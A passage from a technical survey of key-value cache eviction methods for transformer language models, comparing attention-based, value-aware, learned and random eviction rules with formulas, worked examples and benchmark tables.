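|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight received | 4.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Weight from the last two queries | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
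| StreamingLLM, one first token | kept | | | | | kept | kept | kept |
| H₂O | kept | kept | | | | | kept | kept |
| SnapKV | kept | | | kept | | | kept | kept |

All three rules keep the sink and the newest tokens. H₂O also keeps token 2, which received most of its weight early on, while SnapKV keeps token 4, which the latest queries attended to. All three delete token 5, so the next query can't attend to it even if it is relevant.

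### Questions that arrive after eviction

A prompt usually ends with the user's question, so the queries in SnapKV's observation window tend to attend to tokens that help answer it. Often, though, the model has to shrink its cache before the question arrives. A company may load a manual once and let hundreds of customers ask about it, or an assistant may read a set of files before its user decides what to do with them.

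Li and colleagues found that the important entries change with the question. When they gave a model different instructions about the same document, the entries that mattered overlapped less. They saw this as an argument against rules that ignore the question. It is equally an argument against compressing a document with SnapKV for one question and reusing the cache for the next.

For example, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *RazorAttention*, inserted two unrelated sentences into a document of about 8,000 tokens on military construction spending, one giving Mary's favourite number and the other Bob's. They then asked Qwen1.5-7B-Chat for both numbers, Mary's first. With H₂O, the model replied that the text did not mention Mary's number and answered the question about Bob with a string of exclamation marks. With SnapKV, it gave Mary's number correctly, because the question about her had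 been in the observation window, but again produced exclamation marks for Bob's. With a full cache, it answered both questions.

A single example picked by a rival method's developers can't show how common such failures are. Shi and Gu measured the effect in eight pairs of runs, in which Llama-3.1-8B had to retrieve a fact from a long document with 64 or 128 cache entries per head. Their rule rated entries using an observation window, as SnapKV does, but let the cache length vary between layers. When they moved eviction to the end of the document, before the question arrived, accuracy dropped by 87.6 percentage points.

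Moving the eviction removes the question from the observation window and also prevents the question's tokens from drawing on the full document. Shi and Gu separated these two effects by letting the model read the question with the full cache but leaving the question's queries out of the ranking. Accuracy still fell by 88.2 points, practically the same drop as from moving the eviction. Almost the whole loss therefore came from ranking the entries by the wrong queries. The needed entries were available, but attention from the document's last queries did not identify them.

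Tang and colleagues respond by choosing which heads keep a full cache instead of which entries to keep. They give the model random tokens, repeat the sequence several times, and look for heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token or to the token that followed it. These heads, about 15% of the total, keep their full cache. The others keep only the first four tokens, a long window of recent ones, and one artificial entry that averages the keys and values of the deleted entries.

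In a simpler version without the artificial entry, Qwen1.5-7B scored 46.7% on one set of questions about documents, compared with 46.9% with the full cache. When Tang and colleagues protected a random 15% of the heads instead, it scored 38.3%. So we can predict fairly well from attention patterns which heads will need distant entries, even when we can't predict which entries they will need. However, every protected head's cache still grows with the text.

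### Estimating the later queries

Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, try to predict the later queries. They found that the vectors in a model's layers, and the queries the model computes from them, roughly follow a normal distribution. Their method records the mean $\mu$ of the queries so far and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary in each direction. It then adjusts both for the next 512 positions, because models rotate each query by an amount that depends on its position.

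For a query drawn from this distribution, the expected value of the exponential in the softmax has an exact formula:

$$\hat z_j = \exp\left( \frac{\mu \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} + \frac{k_j \Sigma k_j^\top}{2d} \right)$$

The first term is the attention score that an average query would give the entry. The second term raises the estimate for keys that lie in directions where queries vary a lot. Suppose keys and queries are single numbers, and the queries have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Keys of 0 and 1 both have an average score of 0, but $\hat z$ is 1 for the key of 0 and 7.4 for the key of 1, because the key of 1 will occasionally get a very high score. The method converts these estimates into weights that sum to 1, multiplies each weight by the length of the entry's value vector, and deletes the entries with the lowest results.

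Devoto and colleagues tested this with the question hidden until after eviction. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average scores on texts of about 4,000 tokens from RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding hidden facts and tracking variables. TOVA keeps the entries with the largest attention weights from the latest query.

| Share of cache removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
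| Expected Attention | 95.3 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 88.3 | 65.4 |
| TOVA | 95.3 | 82.5 | 77.6 | 62.4 | 24.7 |
| SnapKV | 95.3 | 84.0 | 55.7 | 33.1 | 19.2 |

The advantage doesn't always hold. With 90% of the cache removed, Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.6 with Expected Attention, 43.4 with SnapKV, and 61.1 with KeyDiff, which uses no queries and deletes the keys closest to the average key direction.

Kim and Park measured a much smaller gap on LongBench, a collection of more natural tasks such as summaries and questions about documents, than on RULER. With half of the cache removed, Qwen3-8B scored 45.1 with SnapKV and 48.5 with Expected Attention, against 47.3 with the full cache. A summary can still be good after many individual entries are removed, because long documents tend to repeat their main points. RULER tasks often depend on a fact that appears only once, which past attention is most likely to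 miss.

Expected Attention still assumes that the future resembles the past, but less strongly than Scissorhands does. It can give a high rating to an entry that no query has used so far if the entry's key lies in a direction that queries sometimes take. But a very unusual question may produce queries far from anything in the document.

### Making the model repeat the text

*KVzip* (2025) proposes a more thorough approach. After the model has read a document, the method instructs it to repeat the document one chunk at a time, supplying the text of each chunk as the expected output. It records how much attention each cache entry receives and can then discard the entries that receive little attention throughout.

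The idea is that a cache from which the model could reconstruct the whole document should be good enough for any question about it. When the model repeats the document and reaches a telephone number, for example, it has to look up the digits, so their entries receive weight even if nothing else in the document refers to them. The method still ranks entries by attention weights, but those weights come from queries that cover every part of the text.

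*KVzip* reports that when several questions follow the same document, the cache can shrink by up to 70% with negligible loss, while earlier methods already do worse with 10% of it removed. However, the extra reading takes time. Shi and Gu found that computing the ratings took 8.7 to 13.6 times as long as processing the prompt normally (7.7 seconds instead of 0.6 on Llama-3.1-8B). *KVzip* had reported a factor of 2 to 3.

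Two papers from October 2026 reduce this extra work. *EchoPress* (Lin, Geng and Bourgeat, 2026) has the model repeat only the first chunk. It uses the result to calibrate an estimate for the other chunks, which it computes from queries and keys the model already produced while reading. On Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, it matched KVzip's accuracy with 50% to 90% of the cache removed and needed 1.7 to 19.6 times less extra work.

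*KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) first uses a low-compute method to pick out informative tokens, then has the model process only those again. Its advantage is greatest when very little of the cache can be kept. On RULER texts of 16,000 tokens, with 2% of the cache kept, Qwen3-8B scored over 40 points higher with *KV²* than with the next-best method.

### Learned and geometric scores

Instead of predicting later queries for every new text, one can learn in advance what kinds of keys tend to receive attention. Shijo and Yoshihama (2026), in *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction*, start from a simple property of the softmax. For a single query $q$, the difference between the logarithms of two entries' weights is

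$$\log \alpha_j - \log \alpha_m = \frac{q \cdot (k_j - k_m)}{\sqrt d}$$

One can therefore rank the entries by how far their keys point along $q$. No single direction ranks the entries perfectly for many later queries together, but Shijo and Yoshihama found that one direction usually comes close. They also found that the best directions for different texts were similar after correcting for position. In Llama-3.2-1B, one shared direction explained 86% of the variance.

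Their method, FAS-KV, learns one direction $w$ for each key-value head in each layer, using 192 prose documents and the attention that each document's tokens received from the text that followed. When the model runs, the rating of an entry is

$$s_j = 0.1 \, (k_j \cdot w) + \log \lVert v_j \rVert$$

This method needs neither queries nor attention weights from the current text. For a 24,000-token text, it added 15.5 milliseconds to a processing time of about 1.5 seconds, while Expected Attention added 209.2 milliseconds.

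On LongBench-V2, a multiple-choice test about long documents, Qwen3-8B answered 32.4% of the questions correctly when FAS-KV removed 70% of its cache. It answered 33.4% correctly with the full cache, 31.4% with Expected Attention and 30.6% with SnapKV. These differences are too small to be strong evidence that one method is better than another. The test has 503 questions, so the model got only nine more right with FAS-KV than with SnapKV. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25%.

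The differences between the parts of the formula were clearer on RULER. With 70% of the cache removed, Qwen3-8B scored 78.0 with the full formula, 76.0 with the value lengths alone and 58.2 with the learned direction alone. Adding predicted attention to the value lengths therefore raised the score by only two points, though it helped more on some individual tasks.

A fixed direction also can't adapt to the text. Across four models, the predicted attention had an average rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.73 with the attention that entries later received. But for one head in Qwen3-1.7B, the correlation was 0.87 on questions about meetings and 0.06 on trivia questions.

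*The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) questions whether eviction rules should aim to predict attention. It argues that they should instead look for redundant entries, whose information the model could recover from the entries that remain. Later positions often contain information from earlier ones, so a head may attend strongly to an entry whose content is also available elsewhere in the cache. Conversely, the only copy of a password may receive no attention for a long time.

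They train a small network to give each entry a gate $g_j$ and apply the gates to the weights as follows:

$$\alpha_{ij}^{(g)} = \frac{\alpha_{ij} \, g_j}{\sum_m \alpha_{im} \, g_m}$$

A gate of zero has the same effect as deleting the entry, because the entry's attention weight moves to the other entries. During training, the gates can take intermediate values, which lets the network learn gradually. After training, the model keeps the entries with the highest gates and deletes the rest.

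Training the gates to improve next-token prediction failed. If all the gates have the same value, they cancel out in the formula and the model behaves as if it had a full cache. The original model had learned to work with a full cache, so training pushed the gates towards equal values, which are useless for choosing which entries to keep. With 75% of the cache removed, Qwen3-0.6B had an average RULER score of 4.3, compared with 70.0 with the full cache.

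Gu and colleagues solved the problem in three steps. First, they always kept the sinks and recent tokens and made the other entries share a fixed total of gate values, which raised the score to 44.9. Next, they trained the gated model to match the full-cache model's predictions instead of the actual next token, which raised it to 58.9. Finally, they gave each head enough entries to retain the same share of attention from the last query in the prompt, and the score reached 67.6. When they shuffled these entry counts among the heads, it fell to 57.1.

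The method still uses past attention in its last step, but only to set how many entries each head keeps, while the learned gates determine which ones. This use of attention resembles RazorAttention's, which succeeded in identifying heads that depend on distant text. The full method also groups the deleted entries and keeps an average key and value for each group. With 75% of the cache removed, Qwen3-8B scored 90.1 on RULER and 46.0 on LongBench, 3.7 and 1.4 points below its scores with the full cache.

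### Fast attention and memory use

Rules based on past attention are also harder to use in practice because FlashAttention doesn't save the weights. This affects H₂O most, since it needs the weights of every query. Mao and colleagues note that H₂O's reference software computes the full table of weights without FlashAttention, which is slower. SnapKV needs only the last few rows of that table and can compute them separately. It added 53 milliseconds to the 1.5 seconds in Shijo and Yoshihama's timing test.

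A short window causes its own problems when a model writes a long chain of reasoning. Mao and colleagues explain that, because queries are rotated by position, only about the 25 most recent ones reliably show where the model is attending. A result that the model doesn't use during one stage of a calculation can therefore be dropped from the cache before the model needs it in the next stage. Their method, TriAttention, rates entries using stable patterns in the queries and keys before rotation, so it needs no attention weights while the model runs. With the cache limited to 2,048 entries, the model they tested solved 32.9% of the problems in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition using TriAttention and 20.0% using SnapKV, compared with 40.8% with a full cache.

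Deleting entries does not necessarily free memory either. Serving software typically divides the cache into blocks of about 16 tokens and can reuse a block only when it is empty. Mao and colleagues describe a case in which a model deletes 14,400 of 16,000 tokens. The remaining 1,600 are scattered over about 1,000 blocks, and they write that the software recovers almost nothing. If the remaining tokens were spread at random, about 18% of the blocks would be empty, even though 90% of the tokens had been deleted. TriAttention addresses this by moving the remaining entries together after roughly every 128 new tokens.

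Some published comparisons also report memory savings that the methods did not achieve. Several methods let some heads keep more entries than others. KVPress, the software library that Devoto and colleagues released for testing eviction methods, stores each layer's cache with the same number of slots for every head, so it can't shorten one head's cache by itself. For these methods, it excludes the rejected entries from the attention calculation but leaves them in memory. Shi and Gu found that five methods, including KVzip and Expected Attention, kept 100% of the cache in all their tests. KVzip used 28 to 1,078 times as much memory as SnapKV at the same nominal budget.

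A hidden entry influences a head no more than a deleted one, so the accuracy figures can still show how well a method chooses which entries to keep. They don't show how accurate the model would be if it had to fit into the stated amount of memory with ordinary storage.

Shi and Gu built a method that uses KVzip's ratings but actually deletes entries. In its first version, every head in a layer could keep as many entries as the head that needed the most, and the method kept between 3.5% and 84% of the cache. Most of this version's apparent advantage came from entries beyond the stated budget. When Shi and Gu cut each head down to that budget, the average score fell by 14.1 points on LongBench with 32 entries per head and by 62.2 points on RULER with 128.

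With the budget enforced, the method still scored higher than KVzip in 93 of 160 runs and lower in 22. This comparison is imperfect because the software let the question's tokens attend to one another differently when entries were hidden rather than deleted. The comparison with SnapKV avoids this problem because both methods deleted entries. They also used the same amount of memory, and neither saw the question beforehand. In 16 RULER runs with 128 entries per head, choosing entries by ratings from the repeated text scored an average of 10.8 points higher than SnapKV. When Shi and Gu replaced those ratings with ones from SnapKV's observation window, the advantage disappeared. The gain therefore came from better queries, but obtaining them took about ten times the normal processing time.

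## Attention weights against value vectors in choosing cache entries

Most eviction rules rank cache entries by attention weight, and better queries make that ranking more useful. But even when the query is known, the damage from evicting an entry also depends on its value vector. Since 2024, a series of papers has tried to include value vectors in the ranking.

### The cost of deleting one entry

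Suppose a head gives entry $j$ a weight of $p$, and let $m$ be the weighted average of all the other values. The head's output is then $o = p\,v_j + (1-p)\,m$. Deleting the entry and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 leaves $m$ as the new output. Solving for $m$ and subtracting $o$ gives the error formula used earlier in the soup example:

$$m - o = \frac{o - p\,v_j}{1-p} - o = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(o - v_j)$$

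If three cache entries have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values are the single numbers 2, 3.5 and 0, the output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.05.

| Entry | Weight | Value | Output without it | Error | Weight × length of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 2.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.43 | 0.62 | 1.05 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 2.56 | 0.51 | 0 |

Entry A has half of the attention weight, but deleting it changes the output by far the least, because its value vector almost equals the output. Deleting C, the entry with the least weight, changes the output ten times as much.

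These errors don't add up when a head deletes several entries. If the head can keep only one, the table suggests deleting A and C, the two with the smallest errors. That leaves B and an output of 3.5, which is off by 1.45. Keeping A instead gives an error of only 0.05, because B and C lie on opposite sides of the output and their deletions nearly cancel. For a set $J$ of deleted entries, the error is

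$$\frac{\big\lVert \sum_{j \in J} p_j\,(o - v_j) \big\rVert}{1 - \sum_{j \in J} p_j}$$

Cancellation makes the best set hard to find. In *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction*, Geh, Israel and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem is NP-complete even when the query is known in advance. If all the weights are equal and half of the entries must be evicted, the output stays unchanged only if the kept values add up to half of the total. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split this way is a classic problem with no known efficient solution, so every practical rule only approximates the best set.

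### Scores that include the value vector

The first of these scores multiplied the attention weight by the length of the value vector, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) tested the score on 16 LongBench tasks with two 7-billion-parameter models and reports that it beat rules based on weights alone on a wide variety of the tasks. *SelKV* (2026), which merges some entries and drops others, bases its ranking on the same idea.

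This product is closer to a measure of an entry's contribution than of how much deleting the entry would change the output. Entry C scores 0, although deleting it changes the output substantially. In the soup example, "The" has the lowest score, 0.20, compared with 0.36 for "burned" and 0.73 for "soup", although deleting "The" shifts the output most. Attention sinks also combine a low score with a large effect when deleted, so a rule that uses the product has to protect them separately.

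Later methods score cache entries by how much removing them would change the output. *CAOTE* (Goel, Park and colleagues, 2025) computes the exact error from deleting each entry on its own, and can be combined with H₂O and similar rules. *CriticalKV* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the change and selects entries in two stages to keep that bound low. Its score is roughly the average attention weight times the length of the projected value vector.

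Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, take the last eight queries of the prompt, square each entry's deletion error for each query and add up the squares:

$$\text{score}_j = \sum_{t=1}^{8} \left( \frac{p_j^{(t)}}{1 - p_j^{(t)}} \right)^2 \lVert o^{(t)} - v_j \rVert^2$$

The score ignores cancellation between deleted entries. To justify this, the paper proves that the error stays within a constant factor of the smallest possible if the deleted entries have small weights and the differences $o - v_j$ all lean towards a common direction, so that they can't cancel completely. The second condition held for 91% of the queries checked in two models and 77% in a third. The guarantee is weak, with a typical factor of 10 to 12, but in a direct search over small sets of entries the median error was at most 1.16 times the smallest possible.

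Mai and Kim (2026), in *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference*, treat the output of a whole layer as a product of two matrices, one of weights and one of projected value vectors. Their method, LaProx, borrows a result about approximating such products from a few of their terms. The score is

$$\Big( \sum_t \big(\alpha_{tj}\big)^2 \Big)^{1/2} \times \lVert \tilde v_j \rVert$$

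where the sum covers the last 32 queries. LaProx divides the scores by their total in each layer and then ranks the entries of all heads and layers in one list, so heads compete for space.

The table compares DropKV and LaProx with SnapKV, which uses attention weights alone, and with CriticalKV. In the DropKV rows, the methods keep 5% of the cache, and the RULER texts are 128,000 tokens long. In the LaProx rows, the methods keep an average of 128 entries per head.

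| Test and model | SnapKV | CriticalKV | New method | Full cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DropKV: RULER, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6 | 78.7 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| DropKV: RULER, Qwen2.5-7B | 76.7 | 77.4 | 83.8 | 87.0 |
| DropKV: RULER, Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 78.1 | 85.4 | 89.0 |
| DropKV: LongBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4 | 44.6 | 45.5 | 49.9 |
| LaProx: LongBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 42.3 | 42.9 | 45.2 | 49.5 |
| LaProx: LongBench, Mistral-7B | 40.4 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
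| LaProx: LongBench, Qwen3-8B | 38.3 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 46.2 |

DropKV's large gains on RULER come almost entirely from two of the eleven tasks, both of which involve finding a hidden fact. On one of them, Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.4 with SnapKV and 81.6 with DropKV. On most of the other tasks, the two methods scored within a point or two of each other.

More than half of LaProx's gain comes from ranking entries across heads rather than from choosing entries within each head. On Llama-3.1-8B, replacing attention weights with LaProx's score raised the average from 42.3 to 43.3 when every head kept the same number of entries. Ranking the entries of all heads together raised it to 45.2. When entries were scored by attention weights alone, ranking them together added only 0.7 points. This makes sense because the projected value vectors put the heads on a common scale, which weights alone don't do.

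Both methods also square the weights before adding them up, while SnapKV adds them unsquared. Squaring favours an entry that gets a large weight from one query over an entry that gets a small weight from every query. Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, compared ways of combining weights from many queries and found the root mean square more robust than the mean or the maximum. So part of the gain over SnapKV may come from the squaring rather than from the value vectors.

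Not every study found that values help. *KVCompose* (2025) tried weighting attention by the lengths of the value vectors and concluded that attention alone was a reliable criterion for its method, even though those lengths varied by a factor of up to about 100, which seems a strong reason to include them.

### How much a better choice could gain

Shi and Gu measured how much any score could gain for a query that is already known, rather than proposing another score. They recorded the weights and values for 220,656 queries in eight models, sampling every head in every layer. For each query, they kept the 4, 8, 16 or 32 entries with the largest weights and measured how far the resulting output was from the full one. They then looked for a set of the same size whose output was closer to the full one.

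Trying every set was not feasible, so the search covered every combination within a pool of the entries with the largest weights plus a few others with the largest $p_j \lVert v_j - o \rVert$. In the median case, the best set found had an error only 2% to 5% lower than the error from keeping the largest weights.

The three-entry example above is therefore unusual. With room for two entries, keeping the largest weights gives an error of 0.51, and keeping the best pair cuts it by 90%, to 0.05. The choice does matter in some real cases. In OLMo-2-1B, the median reduction in error reached 18% at the smallest budget. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best set cut the error by at least a tenth for about a quarter of the queries. The best predictor of such cases was the total weight on the deleted entries. When attention is spread out, deleting entries produces large error terms, which a different choice of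 entries can make offset each other.

The figure of 2% to 5% is a lower bound, since a better set might lie outside the pool. Shi and Gu ran a slower search over all entries for 960 queries and found an improvement of more than 1% in 46 of them. They estimate from this that the true median is below 12% in their four main models. However, the slower search settled only 159 cases, and the estimate assumes that no further improvements exist in the rest.

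The budgets were also much smaller than those in normal use. An exact search is impossible at 64 to 256 entries, so they used a rule that repeatedly swaps one kept entry for one deleted entry whenever that reduces the error. In the two models they tested, this rule closed a median of 4% to 13% of the gap. At 256 entries, the gap was only about a tenth of its size at 8 entries.

A small error in one head does not guarantee a small error in the model's predictions, and the paper's own results weaken its main claim. When each head could use only 8 entries, chosen afresh for each query, keeping those with the largest weights raised perplexity by 11% to 78% in seven models. The swap rule removed 43% to 60% of the corresponding rise in loss (the logarithm of perplexity), although in the median case it closed only 2% to 16% of the gap in a head's output. In five models, most of this reduction in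 loss remained when the swaps were applied only to heads that spread their attention widely, whose results the median does not reflect. In Qwen3-1.7B, however, those heads kept just 15% of the reduction, while the same number of heads picked at random kept 77%, so it is not always clear where the benefit comes from.

The swap rule can't be used for eviction as it stands, because it needs the full output for the current query. SnapKV, H₂O and StreamingLLM can run in practice, but with 8 entries per head, they made perplexity 3 to 12 times as high as keeping the entries with the largest weights did. A perfect choice of entries would have lowered perplexity by a factor of at most 1.1 to 1.4 compared with keeping the largest weights. Finding the entries with the largest weights therefore matters far more than improving on that choice.

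### Do the two results conflict?

Value vectors rarely change which cache entries are best to keep for a known query, yet eviction scores that include them improve benchmark results by several points. Shi and Gu argue that differences between eviction rules mostly reflect how well they predict which entries later queries will attend to. On this view, value-aware scores might do well because values help predict future attention. This is possible, since the length of a value vector is related to how common the word is, and later questions tend to be about rare words such as names and numbers.

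There is also a simpler explanation that doesn't require values to predict anything. For a known query, weights often differ by a factor of 50 or more, so a value three times as far from the output seldom changes the ranking of entries. Suppose two entries have weights of 0.05 and 0.001, and their values lie at distances of 1 and 3 from the output. Deleting the first shifts the output by about 0.05, and deleting the second shifts it by about 0.003. If the next query is unknown and either entry is equally likely to get the larger weight, both have an expected weight of 0.0255. Deleting the second then shifts the output about three times as far on average. The less information a rule has about later queries, the more similar its estimates of the entries' weights become, and the more the values should count.

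Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, tested the value term by changing only SnapKV's ranking. They kept its observation window, budget and way of filling the cache, but ranked entries using the deletion error for blocks of neighbouring entries. They ran 96 combinations of 16 LongBench tasks, three models and two budgets. The new ranking raised the score in 72.6% of the combinations where SnapKV had scored below the full cache, and in 32.4% of the others.

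Part of that contrast may be chance. Each score came from 100 examples, and SnapKV was more likely to fall below the full cache in combinations where it was unlucky, so almost any change would tend to look like an improvement there. But luck alone would not explain why the contrast disappeared when the researchers removed the value term. The new ranking also did worse on tasks where the evidence consists of several connected pieces, such as records or code. Ranking pieces one by one can break up evidence that is useful only as a whole. Even where SnapKV had room to improve, the new ranking lowered the average score on these tasks by 0.59 points, while it raised the average on other tasks by 0.69.

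So values can help without better queries. The experiment doesn't show whether they help by picking out entries that later queries attend to or by reducing the damage from the same amount of lost attention. A check by Mai and Kim doesn't distinguish between these either. They found that in every layer of Mistral-7B, LaProx kept the output for the first generated token closer to the full-cache output than selection by weights alone did. A better test would measure how much of the later queries' attention falls on the entries each rule keeps. If that share stayed the same while the answers improved, the benefit would come from the values themselves.

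Using value vectors doesn't make up for choosing cache entries without seeing the question. In Shi and Gu's retrieval tests, a rule that could use the question beat SnapKV in 23 of 48 comparisons and CriticalKV in the same number.

I don't think the two results contradict each other. Shi and Gu's limit applies to a typical head with a known query, while the benchmark gains arise where heads compete for cache space, attention is spread out, or the rule relies on a guess about the query.

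### Changing the weights and values that remain

Under all of these rules, the head rescales the remaining weights, which limits how accurate even the best set can be. In the three-entry example, keeping B and C gives rescaled weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and an output of 2.10, while weights of 0.586 and 0.414 would give exactly 2.05. In Shi and Gu's estimates for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best set of 4 entries with rescaled weights had a median error 1.07 times that of the best set with freely chosen weights. With 32 entries, the ratio was 1.79. For a known query, adjusting the weights can reduce the error more than choosing different entries can.

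Li, Li and Lan (2026), in *MOMENTKV*, try to recover what deleted cache entries would have added to the output. When H₂O kept 128 of 4,096 entries in Llama-3-8B, the deleted entries had less than 8% of the attention weight on average, but deleting them changed the output vector by more than 20% of its length. The average of the deleted value vectors was almost perpendicular to the average of the kept ones, so rescaling the kept weights could not make up for the loss.

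MomentKV therefore keeps a summary of the deleted entries in each head: their number $n$, the sums of their keys and values, and a matrix that records how keys and values vary together. From the summary, it estimates the output that the deleted entries would have produced for a query $q$:

$$\hat f(q) = \bar v + \frac{1}{n\sqrt d}\,\tilde S q$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average deleted value, and $\tilde S$ is the matrix after subtracting the averages. The second term shifts $\bar v$ towards values whose keys match the query. The method also estimates the deleted entries' total weight and mixes $\hat f(q)$ with the output from the kept entries in that proportion. The approximation works best when the deleted entries have similar scores. If a query has a very high score for one deleted telephone number, the approximation will mostly miss it because it averages over thousands of other entries.

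MomentKV also uses the summary to choose which entries to delete, and favors those with small attention weights whose values the summary can already predict. The table shows the two parts separately, using average LongBench scores for Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 49.29 with a full cache.

| Method | 128 entries | 256 entries | 512 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 43.21 | 45.50 | 47.29 |
| Better choice of entries | 43.78 | 45.85 | 47.52 |
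| Corrected output | 45.62 | 47.05 | 47.98 |
| Both | 46.38 | 47.59 | 48.27 |

At 128 entries, correcting the output helped four times as much as choosing better entries, but it also used more memory. The summary needs $d^2 + 2d$ numbers per head, or 16,640 for vectors of length 128. That is the same memory as 65 cache entries, about half of the smallest budget, although the paper gives the extra memory as 6.4% of the retained cache. With 128 entries and the summary, the corrected output scored 45.62, about the same as SnapKV with 256 entries, so the correction still saves memory, but less than the table suggests.

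Geh and colleagues change the weights without storing a summary. They draw $m$ entries at random, with replacement, from a distribution $\pi$ that favours high-scoring ones, and delete every entry that they never drew. During generation, they multiply the softmax term $e^{s_j}$ of each surviving entry by

$$w_j = \frac{c_j}{m\,\pi_j}$$

where $c_j$ is the number of times they drew it. An entry with a probability of 0.1 that comes up once in five draws gets a factor of 2, so it also stands in for entries that were lost. They report results competitive with existing rules and more even across tasks. The correction seems to be essential. When Mai and Kim drew entries at random using LaProx's scores but left the weights alone, Mistral-7B's LongBench average fell from 44.0 to 36.5, well below SnapKV's 40.4.

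Attention matching goes furthest, because it also replaces the values. Zweiger and colleagues build a short cache that should behave like the long one for a set of reference queries, which they collect mainly by having the model repeat the text, as KVzip does. For each key-value head, they try to reproduce the output for each query and the sum of the softmax terms before normalisation. The sum matters because later tokens will join the cache, and if the short cache's sum is too small, those tokens get too much of the weight.

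They first choose which of the original keys to keep. Next, they give each kept key a factor $w_j$, so that the sums match as closely as possible:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{s_j} \approx \sum_{j \in \text{kept}} w_j\, e^{s_j}$$

Finally, they compute new values that bring the outputs as close as possible to the originals. Both fits are least-squares problems, which standard linear algebra solves without training. In the three-entry example, keeping only A's key, giving it a factor of 2 and changing its value from 2 to 2.05 would make both the output and the sum exactly right for that query. Another query would weight the three entries differently, and a single entry cannot reproduce that difference, so the method has to fit many queries at once.

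With a cache 50 times smaller, Qwen3-4B answered questions about long articles more accurately using attention matching than using the eviction rules in the comparison. Attention matching also did better than Cartridges, which trains a small cache for each text, and was about 100 times faster. Shrinking the cache this much caused little loss on some datasets but not all.

The method can choose which keys to keep in two ways. The faster version keeps those with the largest root-mean-square attention weight over the reference queries. The slower version adds keys one at a time, each time picking the one that best fills the remaining gap in the sums, and it gave the best results. Both versions choose keys without using the values, which the least-squares fit then rewrites to make up for what the deleted entries would have added.

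## Evicting at random from the cache of reasoning models

In most tests of eviction rules, a model reads a long document and writes a short answer. Reasoning models usually read a short prompt and write out long working before they answer. In one set of tests described below, the average mathematics problem took up about 90 tokens, and Qwen3-4B wrote 5,300 tokens to solve it. Nearly everything in the cache then comes from text the model wrote itself, and the eviction rule has to delete entries repeatedly while the model is still working.

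Much of this text is repetition. In *R-KV*, Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that three reasoning models wrote 8 to 14 times as many tokens as the reference solutions to the same problems, and repeated words and word pairs 5 to 7 times as often. In one example, a model worked out that 10% of a class of 30 students is 3 students, then went back over the problem 13 times in 581 words.

Repetition causes trouble for rules based on attention weights. When a model repeats a sentence, its new queries closely match the keys of the earlier versions, so those versions receive large weights. In the example, SnapKV, which ranks entries by attention from the latest queries, kept many of the repeated checks. Cai and colleagues' own method, R-KV, therefore subtracts a penalty:

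$$Z_i = \lambda I_i - (1-\lambda) R_i$$

Here $I_i$ is the attention that entry $i$ receives from the last eight queries, and $R_i$ grows with the average similarity between the entry's key and the other keys in the cache. Cai and colleagues adjusted the penalty to spare the most recent copies of a repeated statement.

With R-KV, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model needed only 1,024 cache entries per head to match its full-cache accuracy on a set of math problems. On the harder AIME 2024, where its solutions averaged about 15,500 tokens, it needed 1,536. Cai and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 40% over SnapKV.

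### Random Attention

R-KV and most other eviction methods try to improve accuracy by improving the score that ranks the entries. In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that computes no score. Each key-value head keeps the whole prompt and the 64 newest tokens. Every 64 tokens, each head independently fills the rest of its budget with entries drawn at random from the remaining ones and deletes the others.

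An entry has to survive every draw, so old entries gradually disappear. If the prompt has $\ell$ tokens, the budget is $K$ and $r$ new tokens arrive between evictions, the chance that an entry is still there after $n$ evictions is

$$\left( \frac{K - \ell}{K + r - \ell} \right)^n$$

With a budget of 1,024 and a short prompt, an entry's chance of surviving $n$ evictions is about $0.94^n$, or 40% after 15 evictions and 3% after 57. All entries are equally likely to be removed in each eviction, but older entries have gone through more of them, so the method favours recent text.

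Wang and colleagues tested it on Phi-4-reasoning and three sizes of Qwen3. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), problems from the AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions, and 383 programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Each head could keep 1,024 to 4,096 entries, depending on the task. This was about a quarter of the length of a typical solution, or a third for programming.

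They compared it with SnapKV, R-KV, VaSE and TriAttention. VaSE keeps the entries whose value vectors contain the widest range of numbers, then keeps others chosen at random in proportion to SnapKV's sums. TriAttention predicts future attention from stable patterns in the queries and keys. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | MATH500, Qwen3-4B | GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B | AIME, Qwen3-4B | MATH500, Phi-4 | LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-32B |
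|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 93.9 | 56.2 | 64.2 | 92.2 | 88.6 |
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 84.4 | 60.9 |
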